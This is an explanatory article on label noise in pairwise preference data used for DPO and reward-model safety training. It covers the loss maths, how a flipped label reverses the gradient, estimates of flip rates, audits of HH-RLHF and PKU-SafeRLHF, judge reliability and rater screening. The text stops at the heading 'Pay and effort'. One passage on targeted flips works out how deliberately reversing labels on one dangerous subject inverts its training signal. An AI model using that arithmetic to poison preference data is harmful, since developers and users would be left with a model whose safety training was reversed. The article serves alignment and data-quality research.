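# Quality control and noise-robust training for pairwise preference labels

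## Preference labels and what a flipped label does

Developers first train a large language model to continue text, using a large amount of writing. They then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and decline to help with dangerous requests. Much of this later training uses comparisons. Someone reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training makes responses like that one more likely. Most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a very good answer or a rule describing one.

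A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The label is flipped if the response marked as chosen is the worse one by the standard the label should express. The flip rate, ε (epsilon), is the share of pairs with flipped labels. A rater who picks a funnier but more dangerous answer has flipped the label if the task was to judge safety, but has made no mistake if the task was to judge humour. Flipped labels are common. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) puts the share of wrong labels in the preference data behind such models at 20 to 40%.

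### How a preference pair comes about

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a large early collection of safety pairs at Anthropic. Paid crowdworkers typed messages to a model, saw two possible responses at each turn and picked one to continue with. For helpfulness, they picked the more helpful and honest response. For safety, they tried to provoke the model into harmful answers and picked the more harmful one, so a developer who wants a harmless model has to treat the picked response as the rejected one. A programming error at that step would flip every safety pair in the set. The workers also indicated how strong their preference was, and the researchers left out the comparisons with the weakest preference. The core dataset contained 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 safety comparisons.

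To train InstructGPT, OpenAI had raters rank four to nine responses to each prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt gave 6 to 36 of them. One badly misplaced response can flip the labels of several pairs, which conflicts with the usual assumption that label errors are independent.

Human raters now do less of the labelling. Lambert notes in *Lecture 6* that most current training by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns directly from the pairs, uses labels from a strong language model. Language models can also mislabel pairs, and the same mathematics applies to their errors as to human ones.

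### From labels to a loss

The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It supposes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that a rater prefers response A to response B with probability

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns one response's lead in score over another into the probability that a rater prefers it. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to the Elo system in chess, where the gap in rating points between two players gives the chance that one of them wins. The model allows for some disagreement, since a rater picks the worse response almost half the time when the scores are nearly equal.

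In the reward-model approach, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, developers train a second network on the pairs to score responses, so that the scores predict which response in a pair raters preferred. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write responses that score highly, while keeping it close to the original model.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the second network is unnecessary. The reinforcement-learning problem has a known best solution: take the starting model's probability for each response, multiply it by e^(r/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned round, this expresses the score r through the model's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two scores, so that term cancels, and the probability of the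 observed label becomes σ(s), with

s = β [ log( π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − log( π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ].

The DPO loss for the pair, the quantity that training makes as small as it can, is −log σ(s). The symbols are these:

- x is the prompt, y_w the chosen response and y_l the rejected one (w and l stand for winner and loser).
- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training would write response y to prompt x, and θ stands for its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it.
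- π_ref is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model as it was before this training.
- log is the natural logarithm.
- β is a positive number that the developer sets. A large β keeps the trained model close to the reference, and a small one lets it move further.
- s is the margin: β times how much more the trained model favours the chosen over the rejected response, in log-probability, than the reference model does.

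Reward models train on the same kind of loss, with the difference between two scores in place of s, so a flipped label affects them in much the same way. DPO is still in use. Lambert lists Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3, both from late 2025, among the open models trained with it or a close variant, though he thinks it produces a solid model rather than the best one.

### One pair by hand

Suppose a user asks how to secretly read a partner's private messages. Response A declines and suggests a conversation. Response B recommends spyware and explains how to install it. The correct safety label marks A as chosen.

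Training works through the gradient of the loss, which lists, for every weight in the model, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. Each training step moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. The slope of −log σ(s) with respect to s is −σ(−s), and the reference model never changes, so the chain rule gives

gradient = −β σ(−s) [ ∇log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l | x) ].

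Here ∇log π_θ(y | x) is the direction that moves the model's parameters to make response y more likely. A step against the loss gradient makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, and the size of the step depends on the weight σ(−s).

In this example, β = 0.1 and the model is partway through training. The reference model gives A a log-probability of −40 and B, the spyware response, a higher one of −35. Training has raised A's log-probability by 12, to −28, and lowered B's by 8, to −43. The margin is therefore s = 0.1 × (12 + 8) = 2.

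Flipping the label puts B in the place of y_w and A in the place of y_l, so the margin becomes −2 and the bracket in the gradient changes sign.

| Stage and label | Margin | Loss | Weight in the gradient | Effect of the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training, right label | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | raises A relative to B |
| Start of training, flipped label | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | raises B relative to A |
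| Partway, right label | 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 | raises A relative to B |
| Partway, flipped label | −2 | 2.13 | 0.88 | raises B relative to A |

A flipped label therefore exactly reverses the direction of the gradient. At the start of training, correct and flipped labels have equal weight, so one cancels the other. Once the model has learnt to decline, the flipped label's weight is e^s times the correct label's, here about 7.4 times, so one flipped label on such a pair offsets about seven correct ones.

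The weight makes training take the largest steps on pairs that the model orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues intended this, and they found that a version of the loss without the weight could make the model degenerate. But a pair gets the same large weight whether the model or the label is wrong.

### Kinds of wrong label

When label flips are random, every pair has the same chance of being flipped, whatever its content. A rater who occasionally hits the wrong button produces roughly this kind of error. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) bases its theory on the standard assumption that flips are random and occur at a rate below one half.

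Other errors fall on near-ties, pairs whose two responses are about equally good. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), people compared summaries of online posts, and even the researchers agreed with each other on only about 65% of the hardest comparisons, compared with about 80% of the easiest. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) likewise states that complex or ambiguous prompts lead to more disagreement in preference data generally.

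Other errors come from particular raters and cluster in those raters' work. In the summary project, agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% for the weakest raters on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best raters on the easiest. A rater's standards can also drift over time.

Shared systematic errors arise when most raters make the same mistake on the same sort of pair. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two common ones: longer answers look more helpful, and raters prefer fluent answers that are wrong. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that did not work, although dead links are easy to detect and the workers' instructions stated that lying isn't helpful. Hiring more raters of the same sort would not correct these errors, because they would make the same mistakes.

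Targeted flips are labels that someone deliberately reverses on selected pairs to change the trained model in a chosen way. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lists both malicious alteration of labels and simple distraction as causes of flips.

Some kinds of label error do about the same harm at equal flip rates. Gao and colleagues trained a small language model (770 million parameters) with DPO on summaries and on helpful dialogue. They compared random flips with two kinds of error that fall more often on close pairs, one imitating an uncertain human and the other an imperfect reward model, and found no significant difference. In all three cases, the right label remains more likely than the wrong one on every pair as long as the overall flip rate is below one half. Shared errors and targeted flips don't meet this condition on the pairs they affect, so the finding doesn't cover them.

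The kind of error can affect how well a method detects wrong labels, even when the error rate is the same. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, used preferences to train simulated robots to walk, run or handle objects, and tested a method designed to filter out random flips. When the errors depended on the content of the pair, the method's performance fell markedly in some settings, and in most settings a method with no filter did better. Language models only supplied some of the labels in these experiments, so the result suggests a risk for language model training but doesn't measure it.

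### What random flips do to a preference

Let p be the probability that a rater who makes no slips prefers A to B. Random flips then reverse a share ε of the labels. A label in favour of A can arise in two ways: the true preference was for A and survived, with probability (1 − ε)p, or it was for B and flipped, with probability ε(1 − p). The observed probability is therefore

p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

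Subtracting one half from both sides and collecting terms gives

p′ − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2).

Random flips at rate ε multiply the difference between the probability that A is preferred and 0.5 by 1 − 2ε. With p = 0.9, a flip rate of 20% gives an observed probability of 0.74, and a rate of 40% gives 0.58. At 50% the observed probability is 0.5, whatever the value of p. Above 50% the data favour B, and at 60% the observed probability is 0.42. A model trained on enough randomly flipped labels should still learn the right order of the two responses if fewer than half the labels are flipped.

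Random flips move the probability that one option is preferred over the other closer to one half, so it takes more labels to tell which one is preferred. The number needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance from one half, so a flip rate of 25% requires about four times as many labels as clean data, and a rate of 40% about 25 times as many.

Flipped labels also weaken the learnt preference. Given plentiful data and a flexible enough model, DPO drives the margin towards log(p′ / (1 − p′)), the log-odds of the observed label. With 20% of labels flipped, this value falls from 2.2 to 1.05 for p = 0.9, and from 4.6 to 1.35 for p = 0.99. The margin shrinks most for clear-cut pairs because p′ cannot exceed 1 − ε. This is unwelcome in safety training, where a pair about a request for help with a serious crime ought to be clear-cut.

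All of this relies on averaging across many similar pairs, because a typical pair carries only one label. A model with enough capacity to memorise single pairs can learn the flipped labels instead of averaging them out, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* reports that reward models tend to memorise erroneous patterns.

It also relies on ε being the same for every pair. Li and colleagues write the same formula with a separate flip probability for each pair, and when those probabilities differ, the dataset average can be badly misleading. If 200 of 10,000 pairs concern one dangerous subject and someone flips 150 of them, the flip rate is 1.5% over the whole dataset but 75% within that subject. The factor 1 − 2ε for the subject is then −0.5, so the training signal is reversed and half as strong. Real models generalize across subjects, which may weaken this effect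 or spread it, but the arithmetic shows why a low overall flip rate is poor protection against targeted flips or shared errors.

An allowance for random answers goes back at least to 2017, when Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players on human comparisons of one- to two-second clips. They assumed a 10% chance that the human responds uniformly at random. Half of such answers are correct by chance, so this amounts to a flip rate of 5%, and the predicted probability 0.9p + 0.05 is the formula above with ε = 0.05. They reasoned that people make mistakes at a constant rate even when one clip is far better than the other, whereas Bradley–Terry lets the chance of error fall towards zero. The change also limits the effect of a bad label, because the loss on a pair can never exceed −log 0.05, about 3. The paper gives no measurement to support the 10% figure.

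### From agreement rate to flip rate

For most pairs nobody has a certified true label, so developers have to infer the flip rate from something they can observe. The cheapest candidate is the agreement rate, the share of pairs on which two raters choose the same response. Suppose that each pair has one right answer and that both raters miss it with probability ε, independently of each other. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

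a = (1 − ε)² + ε².

This rearranges to 2a − 1 = (1 − 2ε)², and hence to ε = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2.

| Agreement rate | Implied flip rate | Factor 1 − 2ε |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3% | 0.95 |
| 85% | 8% | 0.84 |
| 73% | 16% | 0.68 |
| 63% | 25% | 0.51 |
| 55% | 34% | 0.32 |

InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which gives a flip rate of about 16%. Anthropic's figure of about 63% measures agreement between crowdworkers and the company's researchers, so the crowdworkers' flip rate depends on how often the researchers erred. It would be about 25% if both groups erred equally often, and 37% if the researchers were always right. For two raters with different error rates, the formula becomes 2a − 1 = (1 − 2ε₁)(1 − 2ε₂). If the researchers had a 16% error rate, the crowdworkers' rate would be about 31%.

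*Learning to summarize from human feedback* allows a rough check on the assumption that labeling errors are independent. Its raters agreed with each other, and with the researchers, 72% of the time. If their errors are independent and equally frequent, each person has an error rate of about 17%. The majority among three raters would then be wrong on 7 or 8% of pairs and should agree with the researchers about 78% of the time. The observed figure was 77%, which is a good fit, although the paper's agreement figures have margins of error of two to four points and would not reveal a bias shared by raters and researchers.

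A bias that raters share is the most serious weakness of converting agreement into a flip rate, because two raters who make the same mistake count as agreeing. If everyone prefers the longer, worse response on a fifth of the pairs, and each rater errs independently 10% of the time on the rest, the raters agree on about 86% of pairs. The formula then gives a flip rate of 8%, but the true rate is 28%.

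Uneven difficulty also lowers the estimate. If half the pairs are easy, with 2% error, and half are hard, with 40%, the average error is 21%, but the formula gives about 15%.

Real differences in values make the formula overestimate the flip rate. Suppose raters never make mistakes, but on 30% of pairs they divide evenly over what a good answer is. They agree 85% of the time, which the formula converts to a flip rate of 8%. *Safe RLHF* (2023) may show this effect. Its crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference, but 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when asked about each separately. These figures convert to flip rates of 26%, 19% and 21%. Some of the gap may exist because the separate questions are easier, but part of it probably comes from raters who saw the same merits and dangers in a response and weighed them differently.

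## Errors found in real safety preference data

No large safety dataset comes with certified labels. Every published error rate therefore measures how often the labels disagree with a second judgement, whether from an expert, another rater or a model. Gao and colleagues based their estimate of 20 to 40% on a table of such comparisons that they collected from other papers.

| Labeller | Data | Labels that disagree with the reference |
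|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | MT-Bench (test questions for chat models) | 19–37% |
| AI labellers | MT-Bench | 15–34% |
| AI labellers | Summaries of online posts | 22% |
| AI labellers | Chatbot Arena (public votes on chat answers) | 22–36% |
| AI labellers | Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogue | about 28–30% |
| AI labellers | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | about 41% |
| Reward models | Summaries of online posts | 21–27% |
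| Reward models | Stanford Human Preferences | 26% |
| Reward models | WebGPT (answers based on web searches) | 35% |
| Reward models | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | 36–37% |

Gao and colleagues call a label noisy if it disagrees with the ground truth, such as the preferences of domain experts. But a model's labels are usually compared with human labels, which may themselves be wrong. Suppose human labels are wrong on 20% of pairs and a reward model, independently, on 10%. The two disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens on 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26% of pairs, so the reward model's measured noise rate would be 26%. A reward model that made no mistakes would still have a measured noise rate of 20%.

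Only two of the datasets concern safety, and both mix it with helpfulness. In both cases the labeller was a model, so the table has no figure for how often people mislabel safety pairs.

### Second opinions on the same labels

HH-RLHF is the public version of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on all the human labels in HH-RLHF and found that the model disagreed with 25% of them. In a set of summary comparisons, the figure was 20%. The paper then flipped those labels and trained models with DPO on both the original and the flipped versions. With the flipped labels, the score rose from 51.0 to 55.7 on HH-RLHF and from 59.4 to 60.2 on summaries.

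The gain on HH-RLHF suggests that much of the 25% were errors. But a reward model learns any bias that most raters share, so it would miss errors caused by that bias. It probably also disagrees with raters on near-ties, where neither answer is clearly wrong. The scores also don't separate safety from general quality.

BeaverTails is a dataset of responses that people marked as safe or unsafe. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that pairs of language models disagreed on 10 to 20% of these responses when asked to label them. Models from the same family also disagreed. If both models in a pair err equally often and independently, each mislabels about 5 to 11% of the responses. The true rate would be higher if the models share mistakes. According to the paper, human raters would probably disagree more than models do, because earlier studies found that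 pattern on safety tasks.

In *Wait, that's not an option* (2024), three annotators checked 50 examples from HH-RLHF and found that more than 40% of the chosen answers were factually wrong. The margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. A wrong chosen answer also doesn't prove that the label was flipped, since the rejected answer may have been just as wrong. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) annotated 6,501 texts from the same dataset for the values they express, and found unethical responses among those marked as preferred.

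*Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024) describes another rereading, which found six sources of unreliable labels. One was the task design, which gave the original raters no way to answer that both responses were bad, so they had to pick one more or less at random.

### The audit behind PiKacHHU

The largest recent audit is a by-product of *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, in which Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested whether DPO makes models safer if they see easy pairs before hard ones. They needed pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one, so they had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, classify each response as safe or unsafe under a policy covering dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment. The responses came from 43,452 pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of paired responses to risky prompts,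 and 49,388 pairs in the single-turn part of HH-RLHF, where each conversation has only one user message.

The model classified 82.2% of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected responses in HH-RLHF as safe. Only 10,931 of the 92,840 pairs (11.8%) had a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. Kumar and colleagues released these pairs as a dataset named PiKacHHU.

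By the paper's own statistics, only about 0.3% of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs combine an unsafe chosen response with a safe rejected one. The high figures above are therefore not rates of inverted labels, and the paper's description of the PKU-SafeRLHF labels as "effectively inverted" does not fit its data. In that dataset, 17.8% of chosen responses were safe and 16.0% of pairs survived the filter, which leaves 1.8% of pairs with two safe responses. Since 2.1% of rejected responses were safe, subtracting that 1.8% gives the 0.3%. The same subtraction works for HH-RLHF, provided that the safety verdicts were the only reason for dropping a pair.

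| Verdicts of GPT-4o-mini | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF, single-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen safe, rejected unsafe (kept) | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Both safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Both unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Chosen unsafe, rejected safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

On this evidence, clearly reversed safety labels make up about 1% of the combined data, or roughly 1,000 pairs. They matter more in HH-RLHF than one would expect from their 1.8% share, because the label favours the unsafe response in about 19% of the pairs in which the judge found exactly one safe response. The figure for PKU-SafeRLHF is 2%.

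Part of the difference arises because many HH-RLHF labels record helpfulness, not safety. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a senator's home address. The rejected response declines, and the chosen one is "Sure, what's your question?" That label may be right about helpfulness but wrong about safety. The 87.2% is therefore not an error rate, because a helpfulness rater should reject a safe but unhelpful response.

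The audit does not set an upper limit on the number of flipped labels, because it only classifies responses as safe or unsafe. In about 35,600 of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, both responses are unsafe. One may be much more harmful than the other, but the audit cannot show whether the rater chose the less harmful one.

### A correct label on two unsafe responses

In PKU-SafeRLHF, the chosen response is the safer of the two, but it may still be unsafe. If a rater marks vague instructions for a crime as safer than detailed ones, the label is correct, but training on it still makes the vague instructions more likely relative to the detailed ones.

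Take again the user who wants to read a partner's private messages. Response A declines, response B explains how to install spyware, and a new response, C, suggests guessing the partner's passcode. A rater who sees only B and C correctly marks C as chosen. Suppose, for simplicity, that these are the only three responses the model can give, and that it starts with a probability of 10% for A, 60% for B and 30% for C. Training could leave it with 10% for A, 6% for B and 84% for C. The margin is then

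s = β [ log(0.84 / 0.30) − log(0.06 / 0.60) ] ≈ 3.3β,

which is positive, so the loss has fallen. The model still gives a harmful response 90% of the time. The DPO loss for this pair depends only on the probabilities of B and C, so nothing in it rewards the model for declining.

A flipped label on the same pair would be worse, since it would mark the spyware as the preferred response. Swapping the responses would fix a flipped label, but the label on B and C is already correct, and swapping them would make it wrong. The developer instead has to drop the pair or add a safe response to it.

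Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Negating Negatives* that when both responses in a pair are unsafe, DPO can only contrast their styles, and the model learns to imitate the harmful chosen response. They report that such pairs make up 47% of PKU-SafeRLHF and 35% of the data Meta used to align its Llama 2 models. Only 37% of the pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF had a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one.

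There are reasons to keep the pairs. A model may generalise from "less harmful" to "harmless", and a reward model has to rank bad responses as well as good ones. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), the dataset's own paper, also distinguishes three levels of harm, and a step from severe to minor harm is an improvement. Kumar and colleagues trained every model in their main comparison on the pairs left after filtering, so they did not measure the effect of keeping the discarded ones.

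Developers can avoid the problem in PKU-SafeRLHF without a new judge, because the dataset labels each response separately as safe or unsafe. *Suan* (2026) keeps these labels in its training data, so each pair records which response the rater preferred and whether each response is safe.

### Why two audits disagree

Duan and colleagues also used two automatic classifiers to measure how many chosen responses were toxic. Their results for the two datasets were the opposite of what Kumar and colleagues found.

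| Judge | Chosen responses judged harmful, HH-RLHF | Chosen responses judged harmful, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective (Duan and colleagues) | 4.0% | 1.6% |
| Beaver classifier (Duan and colleagues) | 33.9% | 8.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini (Kumar and colleagues) | 6.6% | 82.2% |

By the Beaver classifier, HH-RLHF has four times as many harmful chosen responses as PKU-SafeRLHF. By GPT-4o-mini, it has about a twelfth as many.

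The choice of judge alone can produce gaps of this size. Perspective and the Beaver classifier differed eightfold on HH-RLHF. Duan and colleagues explain that Perspective mainly detects explicit toxicity, while the Beaver classifier also detects unethical advice in polite language. Definitions differ as well, since toxicity isn't the same as violating the policy that Kumar and colleagues gave to GPT-4o-mini.

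The two teams also used different data. Duan and colleagues used about 14,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, with one randomly chosen pair for each, while Kumar and colleagues used 43,452 pairs. PKU-SafeRLHF exists in several editions of different sizes, which may also differ in their mix of prompts and in the models that wrote the responses. For HH-RLHF, Kumar and colleagues used only single-turn conversations.

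None of this fully explains the 8.0% Beaver figure. Duan and colleagues state that 47% of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs contain two unsafe responses. If so, at least 47% of the chosen responses are unsafe, about six times the share their classifier caught. The 47% probably comes from the dataset's own safety labels, and by that standard the 8.0% would be a serious underestimate. The true share would also be closer to the 82.2%, though still well below it. The published details are too sparse to determine how much of the remaining gap is due to differences in judge, edition or definition.

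### How far to trust the judge

Kumar and colleagues did check GPT-4o-mini's labels against human labels, but on different material. They took 200 of their test models' responses to harmful prompts from safety benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini had labelled 100 of these responses safe and 100 unsafe. Two of the researchers labelled the responses without seeing GPT-4o-mini's labels, then resolved their disagreements. GPT-4o-mini matched the resulting human labels on 93% of responses, compared with 91% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 84.5% for Llama Guard 2 and 82% for Claude Sonnet 5.

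In 13 of the 14 disagreements, the judge called the response safe and the people called it unsafe. If the same pattern held on the training data, the 82.2% would be slightly too low, because nearly all of the judge's "unsafe" verdicts would be right. The errors would affect the filter more, because it keeps only chosen responses that the judge calls safe. With 13% of those verdicts wrong, about 1,400 of the 10,931 chosen responses in PiKacHHU would be harmful.

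The pattern may not hold, though. The dataset responses are often short and muddled, unlike much of what current models write. In one PKU-SafeRLHF example, a user wants to hide a number plate and steal petrol, and the chosen response says that this is less useful than "hiding the plate in your trunk". Kumar and colleagues count the response as active help with a crime, but another reader could take it for nonsense.

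*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) cites work by Schwinn and colleagues in which models that judge harmfulness did little better than chance on the unfamiliar material that red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harm) produces. Running the judge twice does not solve the problem, because a judge can repeat its errors. In a study by Norman and colleagues, which the paper also cites, the verdicts of two judges in commercial use were almost perfectly repeatable but still depended heavily on the order of the responses.

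A judge's agreement with a dataset's labels can depend as much on its prompt as on the model. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of a range of judges with the dataset's labels on 180 items from BeaverTails. Llama 3 70B agreed with 19% of the labels under a simple prompt and 72% under a prompt that asked for reasoning. Among specialised safety classifiers, agreement ranged from 18% for ShieldGemma 9B to 80% for WildGuard. An audit that treated the classifier's verdicts as correct would therefore put the label error rate at 82% using ShieldGemma and 20% using WildGuard.

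Training results are only indirect evidence of label errors. Kumar and colleagues also ran ordinary DPO on 45,175 pairs built from BeaverTails, using human labels to decide which response was safe. On average across three benchmarks, a judge model rated 72% of the resulting LLaMA-3-8B model's responses to harmful prompts as unsafe, compared with 22% after training on PiKacHHU. Noisier pairs in BeaverTails may explain the gap, as they suspect, but GPT-4o-mini both chose the PiKacHHU pairs and scored the final responses, which gave the model trained on those pairs an advantage. The BeaverTails result also comes from a single training run.

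The 82.2% and 87.2% are best read as the rates at which GPT-4o-mini returns certain verdicts until someone checks its accuracy on these datasets. Having people carefully label 200 randomly drawn chosen responses from PKU-SafeRLHF and 200 rejected ones from HH-RLHF would be inexpensive and would estimate each share to within about seven percentage points.

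## Selecting and training raters

Wrong labels are easiest to prevent before raters start work. Developers who hire people usually test candidates on items that researchers have already labelled, and admit those who agree with the researchers often enough. They then give the new raters written guidelines and practice with feedback, and drop those who do badly. Early projects did less screening and training. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers sent Scale AI, which supplied the raters, instructions and about 100 example comparisons. The researchers found that low agreement on close pairs made quality control harder.

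Most of the public detail on how raters are hired and screened is several years old. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed the documents that developers had published on six families of language models. The fullest accounts were in papers from 2022 and 2023, and later reports contained very little detail.

### Entry tests

For InstructGPT, OpenAI drew candidates from Scale AI and the freelance site Upwork. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the researchers measured how often each candidate agreed with them on which texts were sensitive and on how to rank responses. They also scored candidates' written answers to sensitive prompts, and asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. This last question had no right answer, so the final choice was partly subjective.

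*Llama 2* (2023) describes a longer process at Meta, with four tests. The first was a 50-minute examination in grammar, reading and writing, and the second had 42 questions that included sensitive topics and ranking. In the third, candidates graded and ranked answers in 31 questions that Meta's own team had answered first. In the fourth, they wrote responses. Chalkidis thinks these tests were for the people who wrote example answers and finds it unclear whether those who compared responses also took them.

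The Safe RLHF team at Peking University hired raters through a local firm because it wanted closer oversight, including face-to-face meetings, than the large online platforms allow. Candidates needed good English, and their answers had to match the researchers' answer keys.

NVIDIA relied more on credentials when recruiting raters for its HelpSteer3-Preference dataset (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). It required a relevant degree for science questions, software work experience for code, and fluency for tasks in other languages. The vendors Scale AI and Translated supplied the raters.

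| Project | Raters | Published requirement |
|---|---|---|
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | about 40 | roughly 75% agreement with researchers, 6 out of 7 for writing |
| *Llama 2* | no figure published | 90% on the first part of the language test, at least 27 of 31 answers matching the team's |
| *Safe RLHF* | 70 of about 200 candidates | 90% accuracy against researchers' answers |
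| Wang and colleagues | over 6,400 in 77 countries and regions | degree, work experience or fluency for specialist tasks |

The pass marks are not comparable because they depend on how hard the items were. In OpenAI's earlier summary project, researchers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so most of them would have failed a test with a 90% pass mark on similar pairs. A pass mark that high only makes sense for items with fairly clear answers.

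A high score on clear test items is weak evidence that a rater will be accurate on ordinary pairs. Two raters who each err independently on 10% of pairs should agree on 82% of them. The raters in *Safe RLHF* agreed on only 66.53% when ranking responses by safety. Either the test items were easier than the real pairs, or they tested a different skill, such as sorting single responses into categories of harm.

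Short tests also measure ability imprecisely. Suppose every question on Meta's 31-question test is equally hard. A good candidate, who would agree with the team on 90% of such questions in the long run, has a 19% chance of failing. A middling candidate, with 80% long-run agreement, has a 23% chance of passing, and a poor candidate, with 70%, has a 2% chance of passing.

### Guidelines and practice

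Raters need to know which standard to apply when two conflict. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that OpenAI's raters put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling InstructGPT's training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. If a prompt asks for instructions for writing spyware, a label that favours the response providing them could therefore be correct under the first rule and wrong under the second. Screening raters can't prevent this kind of error, because the rater followed the guidelines.

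When response qualities conflict, the evaluation guidelines also say that raters should usually prefer the more truthful and harmless response. They should prefer the more helpful one only if it is much more helpful, it is only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the subject is not a high-stakes one such as medical or legal advice. Worked examples and feedback help raters decide what "much" and "slightly" mean. OpenAI's researchers answered questions in a shared chat room and rewrote instructions that proved confusing.

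According to *Safe RLHF*, the research team learnt in early consultations that raters had trouble separating helpfulness from harmlessness. The team wrote one guide to the categories of harm, with examples, and another on ranking the two qualities separately. The vendor's quality team collected raters' questions and took them to the researchers, sometimes daily.

For *HelpSteer* (2023), the first dataset in its series, NVIDIA used about 200 raters in the United States and gave them criteria for every rating level, with annotated examples. Candidates took a training course and did preliminary assignments, and only those who passed could join. For the 2025 dataset, raters scored each of two responses on five scales before comparing them, and justified their preference in a sentence or two.

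Raters' written reasons give some idea of whether they follow the guidelines. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to sort these reasons. Only 5.9% mentioned style and 1.4% mentioned factors such as agreement with the user, which the paper credits to its advice to judge substance. But guidelines also teach raters which reasons are acceptable, so someone may prefer the better-formatted answer and then write that it was more complete. The effect of the advice is hard to measure without a group of raters who never received it.

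Training can also shift labels unintentionally. In the 2025 dataset, Scale AI's raters often called one response clearly better, while Translated's raters more often saw a slight difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgements. They also note that the vendors worked on different prompts, so the prompts may explain the difference. The dataset is weak evidence about safety labelling because the guidelines told raters to skip unsafe requests, including a novelist's question about bomb ingredients.

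Developers can drop weak raters later, but this doesn't always improve the data. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that removing workers with poorer agreement "did not help". One possible reason is that a weak rater's labels still contain information. If errors are random, the value of a label is roughly proportional to (1 − 2ε)², where ε is the rater's error rate. This is 0.64 for a rater who errs 10% of the time and 0.16 for one who errs 30% of the time. If each supplied half the labels, dropping the weaker rater would lose a fifth of the information. There is a stronger case for dropping a rater whose errors are all biased in the same direction.

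### Do trained raters label better?

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, ran a small comparison of trained and untrained raters. The trained raters were highly educated internal staff who had been through several rounds of training, and the untrained raters were hired from the general public. Both groups judged 209 pairs of responses and could call a tie. They gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. In most of their disagreements, therefore, one group called a tie and the other picked a winner.

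The researchers then compared both groups with an automatic labeller built mainly on GPT-4. It agreed with the internal raters on 64% of items and with the external raters on 44%. These figures come from only 85 items, which the team picked mainly because the two groups disagreed on them.

That selection exaggerates the gap. When the groups agree on an item, the model matches both or neither, so only disputed items can separate them. If nearly all of the 85 were disputed, a 20-point gap among them would shrink to about 6 points in an ordinary sample, where 30% of items are disputed. The selection also undermines a comparison in the main text of Yan and colleagues. They report 70% consistency between human raters and experts and 64% between AI labellers and experts, but the 70% comes from the full sample and the 64% from the disputed items.

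Agreement with GPT-4 doesn't prove that a label is right, because the internal raters may just have shared the model's preferences. They also differed from the external group in both education and training, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. The items covered general knowledge, logic, tables and mathematics, and training might help more or less when raters apply a safety policy.

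### Pay and effort

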